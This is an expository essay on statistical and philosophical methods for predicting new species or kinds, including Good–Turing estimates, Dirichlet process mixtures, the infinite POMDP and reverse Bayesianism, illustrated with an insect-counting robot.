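The Good–Turing estimate needs neither parameter. It estimates the chance that the next observation is of a new kind as n₁/n, where n₁ is the number of singletons (kinds seen exactly once) and n is the number of observations. For the robot, this is 12/100, or 0.12. Good (1953) presented the estimate in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* and credited the main formula to Alan Turing.

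Turing gave Good an intuitive demonstration of the formula, but Good later forgot the details, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025). Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive it by leaving out one observation at a time. An insect left out of the sample would have been new to a robot that had seen only the other 99 exactly when it is the only one of its species in the sample, which is true of 12 of the 100 insects. If the order of the sightings doesn't matter, any of the insects could have come last. So 12 per cent is a fair estimate of how often the last insect is new, and one more sighting changes the chance very little.

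The argument assumes that the draws are independent and come from a fixed population, but it assumes nothing about how many species there are or how common each one is. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a proof by Herbert Robbins that the mean squared error after n sightings is at most 1/n. This allows a typical error of up to 0.1 for 100 sightings, almost as large as the robot's estimate, and up to 0.01 for 10,000. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) gives a new proof that the error shrinks at this rate. In small samples the estimate varies so much that *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns against using it alone to decide when to stop searching.

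The formula extends to species already seen. Together, the species seen exactly r times have an estimated probability of (r + 1)n_{r+1}/n, where n_{r+1} is the number of species seen exactly r + 1 times. This can give absurd results. If the robot had seen six species twice and none three times, the estimated probability of seeing any of those six next would be zero. Good therefore recommended smoothing the counts before using them.

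| Rule | What the chance of a new species depends on | Chance for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, t = 30 | n, K and the assumed t | 0 |
| De Morgan, no species known at the start | n | 0.01 |
| Chinese restaurant, a = 5 | n | 0.05 |
| Chinese restaurant, a = 14 | n | 0.12 |
| Pitman–Yor, a = 5, d = 0.5 | n and K | 0.19 |
| Good–Turing | n and n₁ | 0.12 |

Much of the disagreement comes from parameters that don't fit the sample. If a is 0 and d is the share of species seen only once (12/30 = 0.4), the Pitman–Yor rule gives 0.4 × 30/100 = 0.12, the same as Good–Turing. Balocchi and colleagues show that in large samples the Pitman–Yor estimate behaves like a smoothed Good–Turing estimate. The robot can reasonably use 0.12, with a wide margin of error, as the probability that the very next thing is of a new kind.

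### How far ahead one can predict

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. I. J. Good and George Toulmin later found a simple answer, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, which comes to 75.

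The signs alternate for a reason. Suppose a species turns up λ times on average in the first period, and the second period is t times as long. The chance of missing the species in the first period and catching it in the second is e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λt)). Expanding the bracket as a power series turns this into t times the chance of catching the species once in the first period, minus t² times the chance of catching it twice, plus t³ times the chance of catching it three times, and so on. Adding up over all species and putting in the observed counts gives the Good–Toulmin estimate:

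n₁t − n₂t² + n₃t³ − …

Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, applied the formula to Shakespeare. His known works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 different ones, of which 14,376 appear only once. The formula predicts that a newly discovered set of works of the same size would contain 11,430 new words. Fisher's model, which assumes a particular distribution of word frequencies, predicts 11,483.

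When t is above 1, the powers of t dominate the estimate. At t = 10, the number of words that Shakespeare used nine times is multiplied by a billion. Efron and Thisted damped the later terms. Using the first nine terms, they estimated 45,188 new words, with a standard deviation of 3,994. Using nineteen terms, they estimated 53,867, with a standard deviation of 702,566. They concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 more words and that no upper limit can be set. He could have known a million more words so rare that only one of them would be expected to appear in the surviving works.

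In a paper also called *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) found that better damping makes predictions reliable for values of t up to roughly the logarithm of n, and that no method can do better for every population. Squaring the size of the sample therefore only doubles the range. Within that range, their method accurately estimated the number of different words in *Hamlet* from a random fifth of the play's words.

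*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) solved the open problem of finding sound prediction intervals for the Good–Toulmin estimate. If Shakespeare's words were independent draws, the 95 per cent interval for the number of new words in the new body of work would be about 11,430 ± 400. For longer ranges, Eriksson introduced a new estimator and proved its error guarantee with substantial help from the AI model Claude Fable 5. In tests that predicted five times as many draws as the sample contained, its nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true number 95.5 per cent of the time for words from *Hamlet*, compared with 14.7 per cent for the method of Orlitsky and colleagues. With 5,000 equally common species, the new intervals contained the true number 78.3 per cent of the time.

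Predictions beyond the logarithmic limit need an assumption about how common the rare species are. If abundances follow a power law, Eriksson's formula for the number of new species is K((1 + t)^(n₁/K) − 1). For the robot's next 900 sightings, this gives 30 × (10^0.4 − 1), or about 45 new species. The Chinese restaurant process with a = 14 gives about 31. Both give a probability of 0.12 that the next insect is a new species, so the present sample is little help in choosing between the long-range forecasts.

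### When the order matters

All these methods assume that future sightings will come from the same source as past ones. Efron and Thisted say they would not expect their results to hold if the newly discovered works of Shakespeare were all business letters.

The robot faces this problem when it walks from the gully to the dunes. Suppose it has made 10,000 sightings in the gully and uses the Chinese restaurant process with a = 14. It then gives the next insect a probability of 0.0014 of being a new species. If the first ten insects on the dunes each belong to a different new species, the robot gave that run a probability below 10^(−28). The more sightings it made in the gully, the less it expected new species on the dunes, even though those sightings may be irrelevant there.

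The robot can check for such changes. If order doesn't matter, singletons should be spread evenly through the record, so about 2.4 of the 12 should fall in the last 20 sightings. The chance of nine or more falling there is less than 1 in 10,000, so such a cluster would suggest that the robot had entered new territory. It could then keep separate counts for each habitat. Balocchi and colleagues point to newer models for several populations that share some of their species, which would let the robot use gully data in its estimates for the dunes without treating the two places as one.

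A source can also change while the observer stays in one place. *NOVA* (2026) uses the Good–Turing estimate to study how often an AI system generates something new. The estimate applies only to the system in its current form. It gives the chance that the next result is not in the current batch, but such a result may already be among earlier discoveries. Similarly, a kind of insect missing from the robot's 100 sightings may already be in its records from last year.

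Sightings often come in groups as well. A log may hold forty ants from one nest. Eriksson suggests treating days of butterfly collecting, rather than individual butterflies, as independent. The Good–Toulmin estimate still works if there is a limit to how many species can turn up together, but the bound on its error grows with that limit. Without a limit, prediction can be hopeless, as in Eriksson's extreme example where all the animals live in one cave and an expedition finds either all of them or none.

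Hidden species cause a different problem. If some beetles come out only at night and the robot traps only by day, 0.12 may be a good estimate for the next daytime catch, but it doesn't measure how many species live on the island. Even an estimate of zero would not show that the species list was complete. Trapping at night would be like moving to a new habitat. If insects learned to avoid the robot, the order of sightings would matter even within the gully.

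### Which groupings count as kinds

The robot's count of 12 singletons depends on what it treats as the same species. Efron and Thisted counted "girl" and "girls" as different words, and merging such pairs would have changed their totals. If the robot treated every insect as its own kind, it would have 100 singletons and a Good–Turing estimate of 1, while using the single kind "insect" would give an estimate of 0. Both estimates are correct, since the next insect will certainly be a new individual and an insect, so the robot cannot use the formula to choose a grouping.

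The philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but if all emeralds are grue, those that nobody examines before the date are blue.

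The same trick works on insects. Suppose 20 of the robot's 100 sightings are of one beetle species and two are of one moth species. Call an insect a "beeth" if it is one of these beetles among the first 100 sightings or one of these moths afterwards, and a "mottle" if it is one of these moths among the first 100 or one of these beetles afterwards. Sorting the first 100 insects into beeths and mottles gives the same partition as sorting them into beetles and moths, so the Chinese restaurant process with a = 14 gives the group of 20 the same probability, 20/114 or 0.18. That is the chance that the next insect is a beetle if the group is labelled "beetles", but the chance that it is a moth if the group is labelled "beeths".

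The robot cannot consistently treat both groupings as exchangeable, and the first 100 sightings give it no basis for choosing between them. Goodman argued that "beeth" cannot be rejected just because its definition mentions the order of the sightings, since whether a definition does so depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "beeth" and "mottle" would have to define a beetle as a beeth up to the hundredth sighting and a mottle after it.

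Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have used successfully in many predictions. This explains why biologists use "beetle", and it gives a robot's designers a reason to build in biologists' categories. But it favours old categories over better new ones, and might have kept biologists classifying lichens as plants. A robot could instead prefer groups whose members are similar in size, diet and season. It would then have to infer the groups from those features, and its designers would still have to choose which features to compare.

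## Inferring hidden kinds with nonparametric Bayesian models

To use the rules for predicting new species, the robot has to be able to tell whether two beetles belong to the same species. If it knows only each beetle's length, it must infer the species from how the lengths cluster.

A mixture model represents each kind as a probability distribution over measurements, called a component. To generate a beetle's length, the model picks a component at random, with some more likely than others, and draws from it. In a finite mixture, the designer either fixes the number of components or gives it a prior. A nonparametric Bayesian model lets the number of kinds in use grow with the data. The Dirichlet process mixture, the most widely used such model for grouping, has infinitely many components, only some of which appear in any finite sample.

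### Breaking a stick

The model needs infinitely many weights that add up to 1. Imagine a stick of length 1. Break off a fraction v₁ and let the length of that piece be the weight of the first kind. Then break a fraction v₂ off the remainder for the second kind, and so on, so that the weight of kind k is

w_k = v_k × (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − v_{k−1})

Each fraction is an independent draw from Beta(1, a), a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 with an average of 1/(1 + a). The concentration parameter a is the same as in the Chinese restaurant process. With a = 1, the pieces average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so a few kinds dominate. With a = 14, the first piece averages only 1/15 of the stick.

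The weights determine how common each kind is, and the model draws each kind's properties from a base distribution. For the beetles, a designer might assume that lengths within a species follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The base distribution, from which the model draws each species' average length, might be a normal distribution centred on 10 mm with a standard deviation of 3 mm.

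### Assigning one beetle

The robot doesn't have to break the stick, because it can average over all the ways the stick could break. This gives the Chinese restaurant rule, under which a beetle joins an existing group with probability proportional to the number of beetles already in it, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a. The robot multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability density of the beetle's length under that choice.

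Suppose a = 1, group A contains four beetles with an average length of 8 mm, and group B contains one beetle of 12 mm. The next beetle is 10 mm long. The robot expects a beetle in group A to be about 8.05 mm long, give or take 1.12 mm. It expects one in group B to be 11.8 mm long, give or take 1.38 mm, because a single beetle gives less information about the average of its species. It expects a beetle of a new kind to be 10 mm long, give or take 3.16 mm.

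| Choice | Chinese restaurant probability | Density at 10 mm | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4/6 | 0.078 | 0.052 | 0.56 |
| Group B | 1/6 | 0.123 | 0.021 | 0.22 |
| New kind | 1/6 | 0.126 | 0.021 | 0.22 |

The beetle fits group A worst, but A is the most probable choice because it is the largest group. If the beetle were 16 mm long, the probability of a new kind would be 0.88.

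Later beetles can make an early assignment look wrong, so the software repeatedly goes through the beetles, removing one at a time from its group and reassigning it by the same calculation. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that takes a random walk among possible groupings.

The base distribution strongly affects the result, and a wider one can make the robot slower to recognise a new kind. A designer who knew little about beetles might increase the base's standard deviation from 3 mm to 30 mm. The probability that the 10 mm beetle is a new kind would then fall from 0.22 to 0.03, because the wider base puts most of its probability on lengths far from 10 mm.

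### Sharing kinds, counting features and counting states

If the robot used separate Dirichlet process mixtures for the gully and the dunes, the two places could never share a species, since two draws from a continuous base distribution never give the same average length. The hierarchical Dirichlet process, which Yee Whye Teh and colleagues published in 2006, solves this with two levels. The upper level uses stick-breaking to produce one list of species for the whole island, with an overall weight for each. Each habitat then draws its own weights from a Dirichlet process that has this weighted list as its base. A species can be common in the gully and rare on the dunes, and what the robot learns about its length in one place applies in the other.

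An insect can also be winged, nocturnal and fern-eating all at once. With ten such yes-or-no features, a model that puts each insect in a single group might need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. The Indian buffet process instead lets each object have several features from an unlimited list. It treats objects as customers at a buffet and features as dishes. The nth customer takes each dish that m earlier customers took with probability m/n, then tries some new dishes, whose number has a Poisson distribution with average a/n. With a = 3, each insect has three features on average, and 100 insects have about 16 different features between them. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) uses this process to help describe the differences between an agent's related tasks with a small number of hidden parameters.

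An agent may also not know how many states its environment has. In a hidden Markov model, a system moves between states that the observer cannot see, and each state produces observations with its own probabilities. The infinite hidden Markov model removes the limit on the number of states. It uses a hierarchical Dirichlet process to make every state draw its possible successors from one shared list, because otherwise the system could never return to a state it had left.

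### The infinite POMDP

In *The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process*, Doshi-Velez added actions and rewards to this model so that an agent can plan without knowing the number of states. The designer supplies the possible actions, observations and rewards; base distributions for the observations and rewards; two concentration parameters; and a discount factor for future rewards. The agent keeps explicit records only for states it believes it has visited and uses a single catch-all state to represent the infinitely many others. To choose an action, it samples ten models that fit its history and searches three steps ahead, giving more weight to the models that have predicted well.

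In one experiment, the agent walked along a corridor of six positions where only the two ends looked different from the rest. It first inferred one state for each end and one for the whole middle. Later it inferred six states from the number of steps it took to reach the goal. A second corridor had an upper and a lower branch that were identical in every way, and the agent never gave them separate states.

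Doshi-Velez then ran the agent on five standard problems, with 200 episodes of training and 100 of testing. A control agent used a similar sampling method but knew the true number of states.

| Problem | True states | Inferred states | Reward, number inferred | Reward, number known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2.1 | 4.06 | 0.49 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 2.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Network | 7 | 4.36 | 6,508 | 7,267 |
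| Gridworld | 26 | 7.36 | −13 | −51 |
| Dialog | 51 | 2 | −1,009 | −1,326 |

The agent usually inferred far fewer states than there were, yet it outperformed the control on three problems and matched it on a fourth. A smaller model has fewer quantities to learn from the same experience.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Partially-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Doshi-Velez, Pfau and colleagues, 2012) extended the comparison to twelve problems with between 2 and 896 states. The infinite POMDP again matched or beat the agent that knew the true number of states. Agents that assumed ten times the true number, as a cautious designer might, did well less consistently. Every method had trouble with the largest problems. Doshi-Velez and colleagues judge a representation by the reward an agent earns using it, and they warn that its hidden states are not in general "real" states of the world.

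### Whether the number of groups is right

Some users do want the true number of components. Biologists have used Dirichlet process mixtures to count populations, for example in genetic data from 216 impalas, antelopes with two subspecies in southern Africa. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, warn that officials may base conservation policy on such studies. They proved that the posterior probability of the true number does not approach 1, even as the amount of data grows without limit, when the data come from a finite number of components, the model has the right shape for each component, and the concentration parameter is fixed. The theorem covers normal distributions and many other common families.

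The Chinese restaurant process is part of the cause. Suppose a = 1 and n beetles all belong to one species. The grouping that puts them all together has a prior probability of 1/n. A grouping that sets one particular beetle apart has probability 1/(n(n − 1)), and there are n such groupings, so their total probability is 1/(n − 1). Setting one beetle apart is therefore about as probable as keeping them all together, however many beetles there are. Setting two apart as a second group is about half as probable, setting three apart about a third, and so on, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

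The measurements only weakly counteract this. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, consider the case where the lengths within a species and the base both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In a large sample from one species centred on the base's mean, putting one beetle in its own group lowers the probability of the measurements by at most about 30 per cent. They prove that the posterior probability of a single group, the correct answer, goes to zero as the sample grows.

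Learning the concentration from the data can help. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that, with a suitable prior on a, the posterior probability of the true number approaches 1. Given the right number of groups, the expected value of a shrinks roughly as 1/log n, which makes extra groups less and less probable. Their main theorem makes strong assumptions: the model has exactly the right shape for a kind, measurements within a kind have a bounded range, and the ranges of different kinds never overlap. The prior on a must also satisfy some technical conditions, which a uniform distribution from 0 to any upper limit does. The theorem doesn't cover the beetle model, because a normal distribution has no bounded range.

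A newer result covers normal distributions and suggests that the extra groups may matter little. In *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani (2026) kept the concentration fixed and assumed K true kinds that share one known, smooth shape and differ only in location. The locations must lie in a bounded region that the base distribution covers. If a is large enough, the number of groups grows like log n, but for any a the share of observations outside K main groups shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, which is one in a thousand for a million beetles. Ascolani concludes that the grouping is nearly right and that the number of groups is a peculiar way to summarise it.

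Users often ignore the tiny groups. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extends Miller and Harrison's negative result to a wider class of models, and shows that post-processing the output can recover the true number if the assumed shape is right. But these theorems assume that the number of kinds and their weights stay fixed as the data grow. The robot recorded 12 of its 30 species only once, so a rule that discards tiny groups could discard real species.

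A designer could instead use a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components. This estimates the number consistently if the assumed shape of the components is exactly right, and *Mixture-of-Finite-Mixtures Wishart Model for Clustering Covariance Matrices* (2026) proves a new case of this for data on brain connectivity. But Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* that with any error in the shape, the posterior probability of every finite number of components goes to zero as the data grow.

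Cai and colleagues assume that no finite mixture of the chosen shape matches the true distribution, but that finite mixtures can approximate it as closely as one likes. The family of shapes must also meet regularity conditions, which normal distributions with unknown mean and variance satisfy. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around the true distribution. Mixtures of up to five normals always stay at least some fixed distance from that distribution, so their posterior probability goes to zero. The same holds for any other fixed number of normals. Cai and colleagues conjecture that Dirichlet process mixtures behave the same way.

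In their simulations, when only 1 per cent of the data came from a differently shaped distribution, the inferred number kept rising with the sample size. They also fitted a mixture of normals to gene activity in 3,008 mouse brain cells. With a sample of 100 cells, they inferred the accepted number of cell types, and with larger samples they inferred more. The robot would have the same problem if beetle lengths within a species were slightly skewed, because it would need several normal distributions to fit one species.

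Recent work has produced partial remedies. In *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025), a standard mixture of normals found five groups in data drawn from three groups, while a version that gives less weight to outlying points found three. Both versions removed any group with 10 per cent or less of the mixture weight, which would eliminate most of the robot's species. The coarsened posterior, another remedy, requires the model to fit the data only approximately. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) reports that this method works when the assumed shape is equally wrong for every group, but splits the worse-fitting group when the errors differ.

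No existing method reliably counts kinds whose shapes are unknown. The infinite POMDP's results suggest that an agent can often act well without the right count, but a robot whose job is to report how many beetle species live on the island still needs it.

### Every new kind comes from the base distribution

Doshi-Velez says the infinite POMDP can adapt to new situations. In one test, an agent could listen at three doors or open one of them. Two doors had tigers behind them and the third had a small reward. For the first 100 episodes, the reward was always behind door 1 or door 2, and the agent learned never to open door 3. After that, the reward could be behind any door, and the agent's performance dipped and then recovered. In a later version of the test, the agent's model gained states as it adapted.

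The state the agent discovered was a new combination of things it could already represent. Opening door 3 was on its list of actions from the start, and the sounds and rewards were on its lists too.

This limit applies to every model of this type. Each new kind is drawn from a base distribution that the designer wrote, so its form is known in advance. A new beetle species can have any average length, but the model always assumes that its lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 mm. If the larvae are 4 mm long and the adults 12 mm, the model will almost certainly treat them as two species. The catch-all state in the infinite POMDP is limited in the same way, because the agent expects unvisited states to behave like the average of its prior.

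One reply is to use a much richer base. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention probabilistic programs, which make random choices, as a radical alternative to their own models. Each new kind could be a program that generates its members' measurements. One program might describe a beetle that grows from larva to adult, and another a beetle whose size depends on the season. If every program has positive probability, the base includes any pattern that a computer can generate, and the objection is much weaker.

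The richer base has to spread its probability over far more possibilities, so each complicated kind starts with very little of it. A common choice gives a program of L bits a probability of about 2^(−L). If the growing beetle takes 40 more bits to describe than a simple one, and its program gives each beetle's measurement twice the probability, the robot needs 40 beetles before the two descriptions are equally probable. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. A language with "beeth" and "mottle" as basic words would favour Goodman-style kinds over beetles and moths.

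Doshi-Velez and colleagues tested a second nonparametric model, in which each action and observation determine the next state. It did worse than the infinite POMDP in all their settings, and they suggest that it may need much better inference methods. They concluded that "a model is only as good as its inference". Searching through all programs for the right one is a far larger problem, and no general procedure can tell whether a given program will ever finish running.

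Programs also make the number of kinds ambiguous. Cai and colleagues point out that counting components makes sense only if different finite mixtures give different distributions. A program can toss a coin and generate a ground beetle on heads and a weevil on tails, so one kind can produce the same data as two. The robot would then have to choose the number of kinds that gave the shorter description.

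A Dirichlet process mixture assigns each specimen to exactly one kind, even if its base distribution contains every program. The robot could find a program that predicts the colour and growth of lichens perfectly, and it would still record each lichen as one organism of one kind. A designer who expected partnerships could use the Indian buffet process, which allows a specimen to have both a fungus feature and an alga feature, but botanists before the 1860s would have had no reason to choose that model.

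## Possibilities the agent cannot yet describe

The island robot is unaware that a lichen might be a partnership, because its records have no way to describe partnerships. Schipper (2024) defines unawareness in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A robot that doesn't know whether a fern is dry can still ask, but a robot with no concept of a partnership cannot ask whether a lichen is one.

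Unawareness is also different from assigning a probability of zero. A robot that assigns zero probability to a spider having been in the trap should be willing to bet everything it has that none was there, while a robot with no concept of a spider has no opinion either way. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) describes a test based on this difference, in which an agent is unaware of an event if its choices ignore both what it would gain if the event happened and what it would gain if it didn't. Such an agent can still know that there are things it hasn't thought of, as the robot does when it expects new species.

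*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives the example of a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. People begin breeding cobras, some escape, and the wild population grows. One can describe the governor as unaware that people might breed snakes. No causal model the governor had considered can explain the result, so Bayes' rule does not determine what the governor should believe next. Halpern and colleagues therefore give their agent backup beliefs, which determine what it will believe after an event it had given probability zero. These beliefs still cover only causal models built from a fixed list of variables, so whoever writes the list must already have thought of snake breeding.

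The governor at least finds out. In another of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe never skips a day, so it never sees evidence against the belief.

### Splitting a possibility and adding one

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson say that awareness can grow by refinement, where a known possibility splits into finer ones, or by expansion, where the agent adds a possibility that its old list didn't cover. They imagine someone wondering whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy. Realising that its language could be easy or difficult is a refinement, and realising that it could be a drama is an expansion.

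Suppose something entered the robot's trap overnight and escaped. The robot assigns probability 0.6 to a beetle and 0.4 to a moth. If it learns to distinguish winged beetles from wingless ones, "beetle" splits into two possibilities, which is called a refinement. If it thinks of spiders, which are neither beetles nor moths, it adds a third possibility, which is called an expansion.

Expansion causes a problem for Bayes' rule. The probabilities of "beetle" and "moth" already add up to 1, which leaves zero for "spider", and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Romanovskiy (2022) points out in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* that physicists who followed this procedure would have given general relativity probability zero when they first heard of it, and would have kept it there whatever the experiments found.

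### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known proposal for revising the probabilities comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Their rule is that when awareness grows, the ratios between the probabilities of the old events stay fixed. If P is the agent's probability before the change and P⁺ its probability afterwards, then for any two incompatible old events A and B with positive probability,

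P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

If the robot adds "spider" as a possibility with probability 0.2, the old possibilities share the remaining 0.8. "Beetle" falls from 0.6 to 0.48 and "moth" from 0.4 to 0.32, so their ratio stays at 1.5. Adding a possibility and scaling down the old ones reverses Bayes' rule, which removes possibilities and scales up the rest by a common factor. If the robot later learns that no spider could have entered the trap, Bayes' rule restores the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

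In a refinement, the totals for "beetle" and "moth" stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot can divide the 0.6 between winged and wingless beetles in any proportion. Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to basic claims such as "beetle" and "moth", because it can't hold for a claim and its negation. Since "not a beetle" now includes spiders, the odds of "beetle" against "not a beetle" must fall from 1.5 to 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92.

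The rule doesn't determine the 0.2. The robot could assign probabilities of 0.9 to spiders, 0.06 to beetles and 0.04 to moths, and the ratio of beetles' probability to moths' would still be 1.5.

Rules for predicting new species can supply the missing number. Schipper proves that De Morgan's rule, the Chinese restaurant process and the Pitman–Yor rule all satisfy reverse Bayesianism, although exchangeability of partitions alone does not guarantee it. Suppose the robot's 0.6 and 0.4 came from six sightings of beetles and four of moths. The Chinese restaurant process with a = 2.5 gives 6/12.5 = 0.48 for a beetle, 4/12.5 = 0.32 for a moth and 2.5/12.5 = 0.2 for a new kind. If the next visitor is a spider, the probabilities for a beetle and a moth become 6/13.5 and 4/13.5, and their ratio is unchanged. But an agent using this process gives new kinds some probability from the start. A robot that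 had never considered that its list might be incomplete would need another way to arrive at the 0.2.

### The argument for the rule

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how an agent chooses. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, restate the argument, which has three main premises:

1. A state of the world specifies the result of every available action. Two actions with two possible results make four states. If the agent discovers a third result, there are nine states, the four old ones and five new ones that are incompatible with them.
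2. At each level of awareness, the agent's choices satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. For example, if it prefers f to g and g to h, it prefers f to h. The axioms imply that the agent acts on a single set of probabilities.
3. If two plans have the same results in all the new states, the agent ranks them as it did before it knew of those states. The economists call this awareness consistency.

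Two bets show how the rule follows. One yields 2 units of utility if the visitor was a beetle, and the other yields 3 if it was a moth. Each has an expected utility of 1.2, so the robot is indifferent between them. Neither yields anything if the visitor was a spider, so by the third premise the robot remains indifferent after it thinks of spiders. Then 2 × P⁺(beetle) must equal 3 × P⁺(moth), so the ratio of P⁺(beetle) to P⁺(moth) is still 1.5.

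The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which someone who doubts the conclusion has little reason to accept. Philosophers who endorse the rule, including Richard Bradley, defend it as the most conservative way to change beliefs. They argue that an agent that thinks of something new should leave unaffected beliefs alone, as it does when it conditions on evidence.

Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in a comment on *Reverse Bayesianism*, proved that the theory barely restricts choices between real actions. When an agent discovers new consequences, its preferences between the available actions can reverse in any way. In their example, which Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a student is choosing between two graduate schools, a and b. Each could lead to a research job or a teaching job.

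Suppose the student prefers research to teaching. The probability that school a leads to research and school b to teaching is 0.8, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2, so the student chooses a. The student then learns about private-sector jobs, which are halfway in value between the other two. If the student now gives probability 0.9 to "a leads to the private sector and b to research", the probabilities of the two old states fall to 0.08 and 0.02. Their ratio is still 4 to 1, but b is now the better choice.

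Schipper replies that this criticism is really about how Karni and Vierø construct their states, but the reversal doesn't depend on that construction. Suppose the robot can use only one repellent, and chooses one that works on beetles over one that works on moths, by 0.6 to 0.4. If the second also works on spiders, it becomes the better choice by 0.52 to 0.48. This reversal is reasonable, so the result doesn't show that the rule is wrong, only that the rule has few consequences for action until something else determines the probability of the new possibility.

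### When a new idea bears on an old question

A more direct objection is that a new idea can be relevant to the old ratios. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. Suppose you give probability 0.9 to an affair and 0.1 to ordinary friendship. Then someone suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. If you give this 0.5, and assume that a party means they are just friends, the probability of an affair falls to 0.45 and that of friendship rises to 0.55. The ratio drops from 9 to about 0.8, and this does not seem irrational.

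A weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity, still holds in this case. It requires the agent to keep its old probabilities conditional on the old possibilities being the only ones. If you assume there is no party, the probability of an affair is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, as before. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether an agent could rationally break this rule in an expansion.

The two rules are equivalent in a refinement, and Steele and Stefánsson reject both. In their film example, you know the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and you associate thrillers with easy language. Once you realise that a film's language can be easy or difficult, you become more confident that tonight's film is a thriller.

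Something similar could happen to the robot. Suppose its records have never distinguished insects active at night from those active by day, and its log shows that the trap closed at 2 a.m. The robot then learns the distinction and estimates that 90 per cent of moths and 30 per cent of beetles are active at night. The probability of a moth rises from 0.4 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or about 0.67.

A defender of the rule could divide this change into two steps. The robot first gains the distinction and keeps its ratios, and then it conditions on the time in its log. Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply artificial because nothing prompts the second step, and the robot had the time in its log all along. The two steps still work well as a recipe for a program. Romanovskiy similarly argues that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but can still be part of a general procedure for revising beliefs.

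Steele and Stefánsson also answer two other replies. The first is that the person in the film example reasoned badly and should have expected a thriller all along. They respond that the person lacked a concept needed for the inference. The second is that a sentence such as "my partner is having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so no old ratio has changed. This would save the rule but make it almost useless, since an agent could rarely be sure that any of its sentences still expressed the same proposition.

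Some discoveries rule out old possibilities, and Karni and colleagues have extended the theory to cover them. In their example, an injured athlete believes a painkiller has an even chance of letting them compete next month. The athlete then learns that the drug is addictive, which adds the possibility of never competing again and removes any chance of competing next month. The extended rule preserves the probability ratios only among old states that are still possible. The athlete took two states seriously at first, and only one is still possible, so there is no ratio to preserve. The extension also doesn't help with the surprise party example, where the discovery makes an affair less likely without ruling it out.

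### Which claims are the old ones

Mahtani (2020) argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that the general version of the rule gives wrong results and that no plausible restriction repairs it. Suppose the robot believes that all moths are white and that nothing else in the gully is. "The visitor was a moth" and "the visitor was white" then both have probability 0.4. When the robot realises that moths can also be brown, the rule seems to require that the probability of each claim keep the same ratio to the probability of "the visitor was a beetle". The two claims must then remain equally probable, so the probability that the visitor was a brown moth is zero.

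The robot could avoid this by applying the rule only to "moth", which makes the discovery a refinement, or only to "white", which makes it an expansion. Its choice would depend on which words it treats as basic, much as Goodman's puzzle depends on whether one starts with "beetle" or "beeth". Mahtani suggests considering what attitudes the agent was already disposed to have towards possibilities it had not thought of. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds with a two-stage process in which the agent first works out how its old possibilities fit into the new set, and only then assigns probabilities. On this view, a rule like reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage and can't be stated properly until the first is complete.

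An agent may also doubt its old probabilities. In an example by Schipper, an agent is 99 per cent confident in a model that gives some event a probability of 1/2, and 1 per cent confident in a rival that gives it 2/3. The agent then becomes aware of a new distinction, which can be added to the first model in 100 equally plausible ways but to the rival in only one. Each version of the first model now has a probability of 0.0099, while the rival keeps 0.01. An agent that always acts on its most probable model will switch to the rival, and to an observer it will seem to have broken the rule. An agent that averaged over all the models would give the event a probability of about 0.502 before and after the change, so the problem comes from relying on only one model.

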